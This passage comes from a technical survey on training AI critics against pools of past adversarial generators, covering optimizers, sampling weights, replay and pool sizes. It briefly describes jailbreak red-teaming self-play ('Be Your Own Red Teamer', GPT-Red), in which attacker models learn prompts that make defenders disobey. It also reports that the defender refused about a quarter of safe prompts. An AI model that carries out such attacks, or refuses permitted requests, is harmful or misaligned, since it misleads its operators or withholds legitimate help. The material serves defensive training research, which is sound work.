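The ablations remove an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its output varied, and an optimizer called optimistic gradient descent-ascent, or OGDA. Ordinary gradient descent moves the weights z along the current gradient F. OGDA doubles the current gradient and subtracts the previous one:

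z(t + 1) = z(t) − η × (2F(z(t)) − F(z(t − 1)))

Here η is the learning rate. The correction damps the tendency of two competing learners to circle around each other.

| Version of APRM, with GPT-OSS-20B as solver | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 |
| Without the entropy bonus | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 |
| Without OGDA | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 |
| Without either | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 |

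OGDA counteracts cycling, and the entropy bonus discourages the generator from settling on a few errors. An opponent pool might also reduce both problems, so the old errors could have contributed a lot to the full system's results or almost nothing.

In principle, the generator might keep planting old errors even without a pool. APRM adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Juneja and colleagues prove that the best generator under this penalty never gives any output a probability of zero. But this guarantee is weak with their settings, which weight the penalty and the entropy bonus at 0.01 each. Suppose the starting generator was equally likely to plant either of two errors, and one now gets 0.1 less reward on average. The best generator would then plant that error about 150 times less often than the other (e^(0.1/0.02) ≈ 148).

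### VARL's two buffers

VARL's discriminator only tells human answers from model-written ones, but the method gives a concrete rule for combining old and new material:

1. Train the discriminator alone for 20 steps before the generator starts to change.
2. At each later step, have the generator answer 128 prompts eight times each. Keep only answers that pass the correctness check, and take one at random for each prompt.
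3. Put the model's passing answers into two buffers. One holds the most recent answers and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. The other, called a reservoir, holds a roughly uniform random sample of all passing answers since the start.
4. Draw half of the discriminator's model-written examples from each buffer, and match them with an equal number of human answers.
5. Update the discriminator, continuing from its current weights, only if its accuracy on the generator's newest batch is below 80 percent.

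By this reading, a quarter of the training examples come from the recent buffer, a quarter from the reservoir and half from people. The reservoir also contains some recent answers, so old answers make up less than half of the model-written examples. The description of the buffers doesn't include their sizes.

A critic could use the same arrangement, with valid errors in the buffers and correct steps in place of the human answers. The accuracy threshold, which is meant to keep the discriminator from becoming too strong for the generator, would need more care. The same concern applies to an error generator, because if the critic catches every attempt, all the attempts get the same reward and the generator cannot learn which came closest to succeeding. But the threshold applies only to accuracy on the newest batch, so a critic that caught 85 percent of new errors and had forgotten half of the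 old ones would not be updated, even though the reservoir held the examples it needed. Checking accuracy on both buffers would fix this. Developers who want a strong critic also have less reason to hold it back than developers who want a good generator.

The paper's experiments vary the reward formula, the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the discriminator's input, but not the buffers. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generator's stories swung widely during training. Training was more stable when the discriminator read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. Both runs probably used the buffers, which suggests that old stories were not enough to prevent the swings and that removing length as an easy cue helped more.

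### Storing errors or storing checkpoints

Stored errors take up far less space than stored generators. A generator with 8 billion parameters, like APRM's, needs about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. APRM limits each altered step to 256 tokens, or about a kilobyte, so one checkpoint takes as much space as about 16 million errors. Checkpoints can be much smaller if the generator is trained through low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. The decoupled game trains its translators this way, and a stored adapter may need only a few megabytes.

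Running the old generators usually takes more work than reusing their saved errors. To draw new errors from ten checkpoints, a system has to load each one, generate text and check that every change is a valid error, whereas saved errors have already passed that check.

In return, a checkpoint can plant errors in problems it has never seen. The prover-verifier games gain little from this because their verifiers see the same set of problems throughout training, and saved solutions already cover those problems. The ability matters more when the problems change. If a critic moves from algebra to geometry halfway through training, all the saved errors from the first half are in algebra problems. An old checkpoint might plant the same kinds of error in geometry problems, although it may do so badly if it trained only on algebra.

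A critic that keeps its weights between rounds may also see the same altered step many times among the saved errors and memorise it. Its training score on old errors would then stay high even if it missed similar errors elsewhere. Restarting the critic each round clears this memory, but the critic can still see the same error repeatedly within a round. The decoupled game's verifier, for example, goes through its data four times.

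How long a saved example's label stays valid depends on what it records. In VARL, labels never go out of date because they record whether a model wrote the answer, which cannot change. The label on a planted error can change if developers find a fault in the validity check. A record of whether the critic missed the error goes out of date fastest, since the critic changes with every update. A system that favours errors the critic misses therefore has to rerun the current critic on its saved errors periodically, though this takes less work than generating and checking new ones. Training itself doesn't require the old verdicts, because the saved error serves only as the question and the critic is rewarded for a new answer.

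A sensible compromise is to save every valid error for training and, at wider intervals, a checkpoint of the generator for testing. The checkpoints could then plant errors in problems held back from training, which would show whether the critic still catches an old kind of error or has only memorised old examples.

### Restarting the critic or continuing from its last weights

A critic retrained from scratch each round has nothing to forget from earlier rounds, because it learns to catch old errors only from the current mixture. If it misses them, the mixture may have contained too few, or the critic may have been unable to learn all the error types together. A critic that continues training from the previous round already has some ability to catch old errors, so the old errors in its mixture only have to preserve that ability.

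A restarted verifier may therefore need a different amount of old material than a continuing critic. After round 8 of the decoupled game, a restarted verifier has to learn the round 0 errors from about 250 examples in each pass. For a continuing critic that once caught those errors reliably, 250 examples might be plenty. The gains in OpenAI's game are also not direct evidence for APRM's mixture, because OpenAI's verifiers had to learn everything again, while APRM's critic has to retain what it learned.

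*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on data from a language game and then on examples of self-correction could cause severe forgetting. The researchers instead restarted from the original model and trained it on both sets together. Neither set came from past error generators. Because they both restarted and mixed the data, continuing from the game-trained model on both sets might have worked as well.

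Restarting with a new critic each round is practical when the critic is small and there are few rounds. OpenAI tested its verifiers over five rounds, and many of them were a hundredth or a thousandth of the prover's size. Restarting would hardly be practical for APRM, which would need a new 8-billion-parameter critic after each of the generator's turns. A developer in that situation could keep training the same critic for most of the run, occasionally train a new one on the whole pool, and switch to it if it did better overall.

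Some systems keep no pool and train only against the current opponent. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026), a single model alternates between corrupting chains of reasoning and recovering from the corruption. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) continues training a critic on drafts from the latest version of the model it advises. That model is not trained to evade the critic. The critic may lose little by forgetting earlier versions of the model, because advice that suited them can be redundant for a stronger one.

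## Choosing which past generators to sample

Training a critic against a pool of stored generators requires a rule for how often each one supplies the training errors. The two prover-verifier games and VARL fix these shares in advance. Prioritized sampling adjusts them based on the critic's results, usually to give it more practice on generators whose errors it still misses. In the formulas below, x is the critic's detection rate on one stored generator's valid errors. Most of the rules come from game playing, where x is the learner's win rate against an old opponent.

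### Fixed shares

Under uniform sampling, each of K stored generators supplies 1/K of the errors. This is the closest rule to fictitious play, and it uses no detection rates, so a bad estimate can't distort it. But the critic practices as much on generators it has mastered as on those that still fool it. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), their full account of AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues object that uniform sampling wastes many games on players the agent beats almost every time. The newest generator's share of the errors also shrinks as the pool grows, from a fifth with five generators to a fiftieth with fifty.

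One remedy is to give the latest generator a fixed share p and divide the rest equally:

share of the latest generator = p

share of each older generator = (1 − p)/(K − 1)

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, with p between 0.6 and 0.8, to train simulated robots that box, wrestle or play air hockey against their own past versions. Raising p puts more pressure on the learner from recent opponents but reduces variety. The opponents are saved copies, so they stay fixed for a while instead of changing with every update.

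Each old opponent's share of the games still shrinks as the pool grows. Rho and colleagues save a copy every 2,000 updates, so a run of 70,000 updates produces 35 copies. With p = 0.8, each older copy gets about 0.6 percent of the games. A developer who wants to keep training a critic on early errors would have to lower p or store fewer copies.

Training against old opponents also leaves less time for current ones. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents for a four-player card game on a small training budget. Some played against the current version of themselves and others against earlier saved versions. With the better of two learning methods, the agent trained against its current version won 43.5 percent of games against three copies of a rule-based player, while the agent trained against past versions won 40.6 percent. Patwa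 suggests that the second agent did worse because it spent games on behaviour it could already beat.

Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, so a gap of 2.9 points could easily be chance. But training against current opponents also gave better results in the other five comparisons, which cover a second learning method and two weaker test players. Patwa did not test whether the agents could still beat their own earlier versions, where training against old opponents ought to help most.

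### Shares that depend on the detection rate

Prioritized sampling turns each detection rate into a weight, f(x), and divides it by the total:

share of generator i = f(x_i) / (f(x_1) + … + f(x_K))

AlphaStar's default weighting favours opponents that still win:

f(x) = (1 − x)^k

With k = 0 this weighting is uniform sampling, and a larger k concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Vinyals and colleagues wanted an agent that could beat every opponent in the league, not just one with a good average. Suppose one stored generator in fifty plants errors that the critic always misses. Under uniform sampling, those errors make up only 2 percent of the planted errors, so the critic can ignore them with little effect on its average performance. With a large k, that generator keeps a large share of the samples until the critic learns to catch its errors.

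AlphaStar's other weighting favours even contests:

f(x) = x(1 − x)

This weighting peaks at x = 0.5 and falls to zero at x = 0 and x = 1. AlphaStar uses it for struggling agents to avoid wasting games on opponents that are far too strong.

Another reason to prefer even contests is that a critic, like a generator, may learn nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. Suppose the critic judges each error eight times. If it has a 98 percent chance of catching the error each time, all eight verdicts agree for 85 percent of the errors, compared with fewer than 1 percent if the chance is 50 percent.

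This calculation assumes that all of a generator's errors are equally hard. But a detection rate of 0.5 can also mean that the critic always catches half of the errors and never catches the other half. The generator then gets the highest possible weight even though the critic's verdict on each error never varies. Developers can tell these cases apart by recording detection rates for individual errors.

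Vinyals and colleagues compared uniform and prioritized sampling in a simplified version of StarCraft training. Prioritized sampling raised the agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1,143 to 1,273. The agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, barely changed, rising from 69 to 70 percent. Prioritized sampling therefore produced a stronger agent but did not clearly reduce forgetting.

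### Settings from three game-playing systems

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and FootsiesGym all reserve some training for the current opponent and sample some past opponents more often than others. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, tested AlphaStar's sampling rule in a simple fighting game.

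| System | Current opponent | Past opponents | How the system tracks results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (main agents) | 35% | 50% spread over all past players by prioritized sampling, 15% on selected problem opponents | Continual estimates, with extra evaluation games |
| OpenAI Five | 80% | 20%, chosen by quality score | A score falls when the agent beats that opponent |
| FootsiesGym | 80% | 20%, with weights (1 − x)^(1/2) | Evaluation games each time it saves a copy |

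AlphaStar reserves 15 percent of the main agent's training games for earlier main agents it can no longer beat and for past exploiters. If there are none, the main agent plays current agents instead. A critic could similarly reserve some of its training for generators whose errors it used to catch and now misses. To identify them, the system would have to store the critic's best past detection rate on each generator as well as its latest one.

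OpenAI Five gives each past opponent a quality score q and draws opponent i with probability

s_i = e^(q_i) / (e^(q_1) + … + e^(q_N))

where N is the number of past opponents. The system adds the current agent to the pool every ten iterations, with a score equal to the highest already there. If the current agent beats opponent i, that opponent's score changes to

q_i − 0.01/(N × s_i)

If the current agent loses, the opponent's score stays the same. Dividing by s_i compensates for how rarely the system draws some opponents. The chance of drawing opponent i and beating it is s_i × x_i, so its score falls by an average of 0.01 × x_i/N per game against the pool, regardless of s_i.

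These scores respond slowly to forgetting because they never rise. Suppose that, in a fixed pool of five generators, the critic catches one generator's errors 98 percent of the time and another's 50 percent of the time. After 5,000 draws from the pool, their scores differ by 4.8 on average, and the easier generator's share of draws is less than a hundredth of the harder one's. If the critic then forgot how to catch any of the easier generator's errors, that generator's score would stop falling, but the two shares would not be equal until about 4,800 draws later. By contrast, a weight based on x can change as soon as the system measures the detection rate again.

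In FootsiesGym, the system also smooths its win-rate estimates over time and starts the estimate for each newly stored copy at a neutral 0.5. Its exponent of 1/2 makes the weighting fairly gentle. McDonald and colleagues compared the method with ordinary self-play, changing only the opponents. Across five training runs per method, the agents trained against past opponents won more direct matches than they lost. But the two methods' final agents did not differ significantly in how well they performed against new agents trained specifically to beat them. McDonald and colleagues tuned every method only lightly.

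### Five generators compared

In this invented example, a pool contains five generators, and the critic's detection rates, from oldest to newest, are 0.98, 0.95, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.50. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that come from each generator.

| Rule | Generator 1 (0.98) | Generator 2 (0.95) | Generator 3 (0.70) | Generator 4 (0.80) | Generator 5 (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
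| Uniform | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% latest, the rest uniform | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| (1 − x)^2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 10.4 | 65.3 |
| x(1 − x) | 2.9 | 6.9 | 30.6 | 23.3 | 36.4 |
| FootsiesGym's settings | 2.1 | 3.3 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 80 |

The critic catches fewer errors from generator 3 than from generator 4, even though generator 3 is older. It may have forgotten how to catch some of generator 3's errors, or they may always have been harder to catch. Either way, the rules that use detection rates sample generator 3 more often than generator 4, while the plain 80 percent rule samples both equally.

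The plain rule supplies hard examples surprisingly well. The critic currently misses about 43 percent of the errors in the mixture it produces, compared with 42 percent under (1 − x)^2 and 21 percent under uniform sampling. The plain rule also samples generator 1 almost fifty times as often as (1 − x)^2 does. It works well here because the newest generator is also the hardest for the critic. If generator 3 had the lowest detection rate, the plain rule would still draw only 5 percent of the examples from it.

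No detection rate in the example is below 0.5, so both weightings put the generators in the same order. The weightings differ sharply for a generator whose errors the critic almost never catches. If a sixth generator had a detection rate of 0.05, (1 − x)^2 would give it 70 percent of the errors, compared with 6.5 percent under x(1 − x).

The better choice depends on why the rate is so low. If the errors are still too subtle for the critic to learn from, devoting 70 percent of training to them is wasteful. If the critic used to catch them, it needs the practice, but weighting by x(1 − x) will not provide it, because a generator whose detection rate falls from 0.95 to 0.05 keeps the same weight. Reserving a separate share of training for forgotten opponents, as AlphaStar does, would provide that practice.

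### Mastered generators and stale estimates

Steep weightings can cause the forgetting that the pool is meant to prevent. With a weight of (1 − x)^2, where x is the critic's estimated catch rate for a generator, a batch of 1,000 planted errors includes about one from generator 1. If the critic catches every error in a test of that generator, the estimated catch rate is 1 and the weight is zero. A system that updates its estimates only from training errors would then never draw from that generator again, so it could not detect a later decline in the critic's catch rate.

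Estimates go out of date even when no generator has a zero weight. Suppose the critic's true detection rate on generator 1 has fallen from 0.98 to 0.70. With an up-to-date estimate, the (1 − x)^2 rule would raise the generator's share from 0.1 to 19 percent. But at one error per batch, collecting 100 new verdicts takes about 100 batches. Separate evaluation avoids this delay, which is why AlphaStar and FootsiesGym play extra games to measure win rates.

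The evaluation set also has to be large enough to estimate detection rates precisely. With 100 errors and a true detection rate of 0.95, estimates of 0.93 and 0.97 are both quite likely. Under (1 − x)^2, the lower estimate produces more than five times the weight of the higher one. Averaging over several evaluations reduces this noise but makes the estimate slower to reflect a real fall in the detection rate. A smaller exponent makes the shares less sensitive to small differences in x.

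A minimum share m limits the damage from a bad estimate:

share of generator i = m + (1 − K × m) × f(x_i) / (f(x_1) + … + f(x_K))

Adding a 5 percent minimum to (1 − x)^2 weighting raises generator 1's share from 0.1 to 5.1 percent and lowers generator 5's from 65.3 to 54.0 percent. The minimum has to shrink as the pool grows, because fifty generators cannot each have 5 percent. Reserving a fixed part of each batch, such as a fifth, for uniform sampling may be easier.

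*Curriculum Learning for Countdown Reasoning in RL Fine-Tuning*, a Stanford student project by Li, offers weak evidence of the danger. Li trained a small language model to combine given numbers into a target using arithmetic. One version chose problems with weights of 0.05 + x(1 − x), where x was the model's success rate on the problem. Its accuracy on the easier, three-number problems was 54.9 percent, compared with 74.2 percent under ordinary sampling. Li concludes that the model forgot solved problems because it stopped practising them.

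This was a single run with 50 test problems, and accuracy on the harder problems also fell, from 33.4 to 24.8 percent. Li also gave untried problems a weight of 4, more than thirteen times the highest weight a tried problem could have, so sampling may have been close to uniform for much of the training. If forgetting was the cause, the floor of 0.05 did not prevent it, even though the system could still draw a solved problem one-sixth as often as a half-solved one.

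### Errors that only look hard

Harmless edits that the validity check fails to catch also distort the weights. Each time the critic correctly accepts one, the system counts a miss, so the generator gains weight because of its bad labels.

Suppose that 20 percent of generator 3's supposed errors are harmless and that the critic correctly accepts all of them. The critic's measured detection rate is 0.70, but it catches 87.5 percent of the real errors. Under (1 − x)^2, the mistaken rate makes the generator's weight almost six times too large, so the critic trains on more correct steps that are labeled as errors. Before a developer gives a generator a large share, people or a stronger check than the one in the training loop should therefore examine a sample of the errors that the critic missed.

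Ignoring false alarms causes a different problem. A critic that objects to everything has a detection rate of 1 on every generator, so every weight is zero and the formula no longer works. A weaker tendency to object is harder to notice. For example, generator 2 might edit unusually long steps, and the critic might flag 95 percent of the altered versions but also 60 percent of the originals. The critic would appear to have almost mastered this generator if judged by detection rate alone, even though it often can't tell the generator's errors from correct work.

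One solution is to test the critic on each altered step and its original, then average its accuracy on the two kinds of step. For generator 2, this gives (0.95 + 0.40)/2 = 0.675. Using that score as x would increase the generator's weight under (1 − x)^2 about forty-fold. The system should calculate all the weights this way, because a critic that guesses scores 0.5 whatever proportion of steps it flags. Alternatively, if the critic gives a numerical score, developers can set its threshold so that the false alarm rate is the same for every generator, then compare detection rates.

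### Replaying single failures

Instead of choosing a generator, a system can store the individual errors the critic missed and replay them. In the example, practice on generator 5 includes the half of its errors that the critic already catches, while replay can concentrate on the half it misses.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses this approach to train language models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers. One model plays both attacker and defender, and another judges how unsafe each answer is. The judge's score determines the defender's reward, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the reward falls below a threshold, the system stores the attack prompt in a pool. It keeps a separate pool of goals for which the attacker failed to write a successful prompt.

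The system chooses what to replay by giving each stored item a priority:

(1 − r) + c × √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here N is the number of items in the pool, n is the number of times the system has replayed this one, and c is a constant. The first term raises the priority of items the model handles badly, and the second raises the priority of items the system has rarely replayed. With 1,000 items and c = 0.5, an item that still earns no reward after 20 replays has a priority of 1.29. An item with a reward of 0.5 that the system has never replayed has a priority of 1.81, so the system replays it first. This prevents the system from spending most of its training on a few impossible items.

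After each replay, the system replaces the item's stored reward with the new one and deletes the item if the new reward has reached the threshold. Critic training could use the same procedure. The stored items would be altered steps, and r would be the fraction of several critic verdicts that flag the error. As in OpenAI's game, each replayed error would need to be paired with a correct step, preferably the original step that was altered.

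Wang and colleagues tested versions without replay and without the priority rule. The table shows each version's attack success rate, averaged over six jailbreak methods; lower is better.

| Model | No replay | Replay without the priority rule | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Vicuna | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Mistral | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

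Replay helped all four models on average. The priority rule made a large difference for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, but for Mistral it gave slightly worse results on three of the six attacks. Replay also adds examples to each training batch, so the version without it may have had less training overall. The test attacks were established methods, not prompts from earlier versions of the attacker, so the results don't show whether replay prevents forgetting.

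Refusing a safe request is equivalent to a false alarm here. The full system refused 24 to 25 percent of the safe prompts in one benchmark, fewer than the four other defences in the comparison. The comparison leaves out undefended models and versions of the system without replay, so replay might still have made the models refuse safe prompts more often.

The deletion rule does not detect forgetting, because a stored error leaves the pool once the critic catches it, and the critic is not tested on it again. Errors that the critic catches the first time never enter the pool, which in the example would exclude 98 percent of generator 1's errors. A developer could keep a random sample of caught errors, retest the critic on them occasionally and add any it now misses to the pool.

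Harmless edits are an even bigger problem for replay than for sampling whole generators. When 20 percent of generator 3's supposed errors are harmless, they make up two-thirds of the critic's apparent misses. A replay pool of these misses would therefore be mostly mislabeled, and the critic could stop missing the mislabeled examples only by learning to flag correct work. Any supposed error that the critic still misses after many replays should get a second validity check before the critic trains on it again.

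## How many past versions to keep

Sampling weights only affect generators that are still in the pool, so a developer also has to decide which ones to store. "Pool size" loosely refers to four separate choices: how many versions to keep, how far apart in training to save them, what rule to use for discarding them, and what share of each training batch should come from past versions.

A pool of ten past versions can cover a short or long stretch of training, depending on how often versions are saved. If the system always drops the oldest version, saving one every 10 updates covers the last 100 updates, while saving one every 500 covers the last 5,000. Neither pool has much effect if it supplies only 1 percent of each training batch.

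### Which version to drop

A first-in-first-out pool, or ring buffer, overwrites its oldest entry when full, as VARL's recent buffer does. With K slots and m updates between snapshots, it covers about the last K × m updates.

A reservoir, like VARL's other buffer, keeps a random sample of everything so far. Both rules are common in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks one after another. *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) sets out the reservoir algorithm, which Jeffrey Vitter published in 1985:

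1. Store the first K snapshots.
2. When snapshot n arrives, draw a random whole number i from 1 to n.
3. If i is at most K, put the new snapshot in slot i and delete the old one. Otherwise, discard the new snapshot.

Every snapshot so far then has the same chance, K/n, of being in the pool. The newest one enters with exactly this probability. An older one was in the pool with probability K/(n − 1) and now loses its slot with probability 1/n, so its chance becomes

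K/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = K/n

With 10 slots and 100 snapshots, each snapshot has a 10 percent chance of being in the reservoir, so on average the reservoir holds two of the first 20. A first-in-first-out pool of the same size holds only snapshots 91 to 100.

Which snapshots a small reservoir holds depends heavily on chance. In this example, it has a 10 percent chance of holding none of the first 20 snapshots and a 33 percent chance of holding none of the last ten, so the critic needs a separate supply of recent errors. Chance matters much less when storing errors instead of snapshots, because a pool of errors can have thousands of slots.

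With only a few slots, a fixed schedule is more dependable. Whenever the pool fills, the system can drop every second snapshot and then save half as often. After 100 snapshots, a ten-slot pool holds snapshots 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 and 96.

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019) reports a similar pattern for stored training examples. Reservoir sampling did better than rules that guaranteed each class an equal number of examples, except when the memory was tiny. The paper suggests starting with reservoir sampling and switching to a fixed number of slots per class once any class is down to one example. The same method could be used for a pool of stored errors, with error types as the classes.

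The poker agents described earlier offer only an indirect comparison of the two rules. Learning diverged when Heinrich and Silver replaced a reservoir with a sliding window, but that reservoir, with room for 2 million entries, recorded an agent's own behaviour. The successful agents stored their experience against opponents, which is closer to a critic's training data, in a first-in-first-out memory of 200,000 entries. Their opponents mostly followed an average of their past strategies, so even recent games contained old behaviour. An error generator that always uses its newest strategy does not give the critic such examples of old behaviour.

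### Dilution

Suppose a batch contains 256 planted errors and 20 percent of them, about 51, come from past versions of the generator. Sampling equally from 50 stored versions gives about one error per version, while sampling from five gives about ten. Taking ten from each of the 50 would require 500 errors, nearly twice the whole batch.

The effect of keeping many versions depends on how much they differ. If the 50 versions form five groups of ten that plant much the same errors, the critic still gets about ten errors of each kind per batch. Uneven groups are more of a problem. If only five of the 50 date from the period when the generator planted miscounts, the critic gets about five miscounts per batch. Storing one version from each of five periods would raise that to about ten.

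OpenAI's prover-verifier game gave each earlier round a constant share of the training data, so no round's share shrank as more rounds were added. But data from earlier rounds then makes up more of the total each round, which can't continue for long.

A long memory can also make a learner slow to react. *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper* (2015) modeled a population playing the game and found that agents with longer memories judged the best strategy more accurately, but excessively long memories made the population start cycling. A critic trained mostly on old errors might likewise respond too late to a new kind, although it faces one generator rather than a whole population learning at once.

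### Tests of pool size

The most direct test of history length and cycling comes from Core War, a programming game in which short programs run in the same simulated memory and win by crashing each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write and modify these programs. In each round, an evolutionary search looks for a program that does well in a shared battle against earlier winners. The system then freezes the new winner and adds it to the list of opponents.

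The team ran this process from 96 different human-written programs and compared three history lengths. New programs faced only the latest winner, the last three winners, or all earlier winners, of which there were at most ten. To measure cycling, the team counted trios of winners that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Runs with the full history had 77 percent fewer of these trios than runs with only the latest winner.

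Some of this drop is expected, because training against the full history selects each winner for success against the earlier ones. The team also tested the winners against 317 human-written programs. At every history length, winners from later rounds tended to beat or tie with a larger share of these programs, so training against only the latest winner still produced general progress despite more cycling. Every search started with all the earlier winners as material to modify, whatever the history length, so old strategies stayed available even when new programs no longer had to beat them.

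Dilution occurs here too, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of the opposition, from half for the second to a tenth for the tenth. The winners' behaviour changed less from round to round as the runs went on, and Kumar and colleagues expected some of this slowdown because the opposition was changing less. A critic whose behaviour settles late in training may similarly be facing a pool that barely changes, so stability alone is not evidence that it has learned to catch every error.

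Researchers have tested larger pools in generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2017) trained each model against a queue of the other's past versions. The table gives averages over ten runs for two tests. The first counts how many of the 1,000 possible combinations of three handwritten digits the generator produced. The second measures how closely the generator can reproduce unseen photographs, and lower numbers are better.

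| Past versions | Digit combinations produced | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 629 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 743 | 56.7 |
| 10 | 795 | 53.8 |
| 25 | Not reported | 46.8 |

The benefit was still growing at 25 versions. Reconstruction error fell by about 0.57 for each of the first five versions and by 0.46 for each of the last 15. But every update used all the stored models, so computation grew in proportion to their number. With a fixed batch size, a critic would train on fewer errors from each version as more were stored, and the gains might stop sooner.

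Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Fictitious GAN*, tested pools of up to five past versions. Image quality tended to improve as the pool grew, apart from a slight dip at four that they attribute to chance.

Both studies lengthened the generator's and the discriminator's histories together, so the benefit could have come from either. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) reports a test of past discriminators alone, on a simple artificial task. Training the generator against several of them did not visibly improve stability, even when they came from more widely spaced points in training, because the generator exploited their fixed weaknesses. This makes past generators more likely to be the source of the gains, but none of these tests measured whether the discriminator could still recognise old fakes.

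### When a small pool is enough

In a hypothetical version of rock, paper, scissors with several skill levels, a player at a higher level always beats one at a lower level. If the pool contains only a novice who plays rock, a novice who plays paper can beat it, and training may cycle among novices. If the pool contains one novice who plays rock, one who plays paper and one who plays scissors, only a more skilled player can beat all three. Adding more novices who play rock would not help, because the same novice who plays paper could beat them all.

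Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove a general version of this argument. In a game with such levels, a pool can guarantee progress if it is large enough to cover a whole level. They also simulated training in games such as Connect Four and tic-tac-toe, using roughly 1,000 sampled strategies per game. Each step replaced the oldest strategy in the pool with the weakest one that beat the pool on average. Training with small pools cycled, but above a critical pool size it reached the best strategies in almost every game. A pool of one was enough in an artificial game where stronger players always beat weaker ones, while no pool size prevented cycling in another artificial game, the Disc game.

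The critical size is hard to predict. Finding the size of a level requires exploring the entire game, and *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that the pool size needed for chess did not always match the size of the largest group of strategies at a similar level. These results concern games in which both players choose from the same strategies, unlike a critic and an error generator. They still suggest basing the number of versions to keep on how many kinds of error the generator has planted, rather than on how many updates it has had. If it has moved through five kinds, five well-chosen versions may be enough. Ten neighbouring checkpoints, such as those from APRM's five-update turns, may be no better than one.

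A pool can also be small if each new opponent is harder than the last for every version of the learner. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacker to write prompts that make a language model, the defender, disobey its instructions. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at doing this to every saved version of the defender. This makes cycling unlikely, but the defender could still forget how to resist old attacks that the newest attacker no longer uses.

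### Choosing snapshots by behaviour

Evenly spaced snapshots can still be redundant, because a generator may change quickly for a few hundred updates and then hardly at all for thousands. A reservoir has the same weakness. *Improving Replay Sample Selection and Storage for Less Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2023) points out that it does not distinguish informative examples from redundant ones. Grnarova and colleagues saved models often at first and less often later, but their queue still dropped the oldest models.

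A developer could instead store a new snapshot only if it behaves differently from those already in the pool. Every candidate would plant errors in the same set of problems, and the system would record the mix of error types. Suppose three snapshots produce these mixes:

| Snapshot | Miscounts | Misread rules | Unweighted averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 41 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
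| 60 | 10% | 65% | 25% |

Only 2 percent of snapshot 40's errors would have to change type to match snapshot 41's mix of error types, compared with 60 percent to match snapshot 60's. If the threshold for storing a new version is 20 percent and snapshot 40 is already in the pool, the system skips 41 and stores 60. When the pool is full, the system can drop one of the two most similar versions. The threshold has to allow for chance, since two identical generators would typically differ by about 5 percent if each planted 200 test errors.

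If the system recorded only error types, it would miss a generator that still plants miscounts but hides them better. It can detect this change by also recording how often several frozen critics catch each snapshot's errors. Kumar and colleagues similarly describe each of their programs by its results against the same human-written opponents.

Their evolutionary search also sorts candidate programs into a grid by behaviour and keeps the best one in each cell. With a single cell instead of a grid, the search found weaker programs, especially in later rounds. The grid kept variety among candidates, not opponents, but a similar grid could hold the pool of generators, sorted by their most common error type and by how often a frozen critic detects their errors.

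### Storage and running costs

Hardware often determines the size of a pool. Ge and colleagues stopped at five past models in their image experiments because their graphics processors ran out of memory. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) usually uses at most five models at once for the same reason, although it trains them side by side instead of saving past versions.

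A system doesn't have to load every version it stores. Game-Guided Skill Discovery, a robot-training system from Rho and colleagues, runs 4,096 simulated matches in parallel and never discards a saved opponent. It divides the matches into ten groups, or four for air hockey, and redraws each group's shared opponent every 200 updates. In the wrestling game, six groups face the latest copy and four face older ones. Near the end of training, the pool holds about 33 older copies, and the system draws from them 40 times between saves. It therefore picks each older copy about once in 2,000 updates, then uses it as the opponent in a tenth of the matches for 200 updates.

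For boxing, the system saves copies twice as often and gives the latest one 30 percent of the groups, less than the 60 to 80 percent in the paper's main text. The final boxing agent won more than 80 percent of its matches against every earlier copy. In all four games, the final agent won or drew more than half of its matches against every copy. Two equally good agents would also reach at least half by this measure, so this result rules out only a serious decline. Rho and colleagues did not test other pool sizes, so a much smaller pool might have worked just as well.

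Loading ten generators of APRM's size takes about 160 gigabytes of GPU memory, not counting the critic. Low-rank adapters greatly reduce the memory needed. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trains an attacker and the agent it attacks as separate adapters on one fixed base model, and old generators could share a base model in the same way. If each adapter has 40 million weights, 50 of them add 4 gigabytes to the base model's 16.

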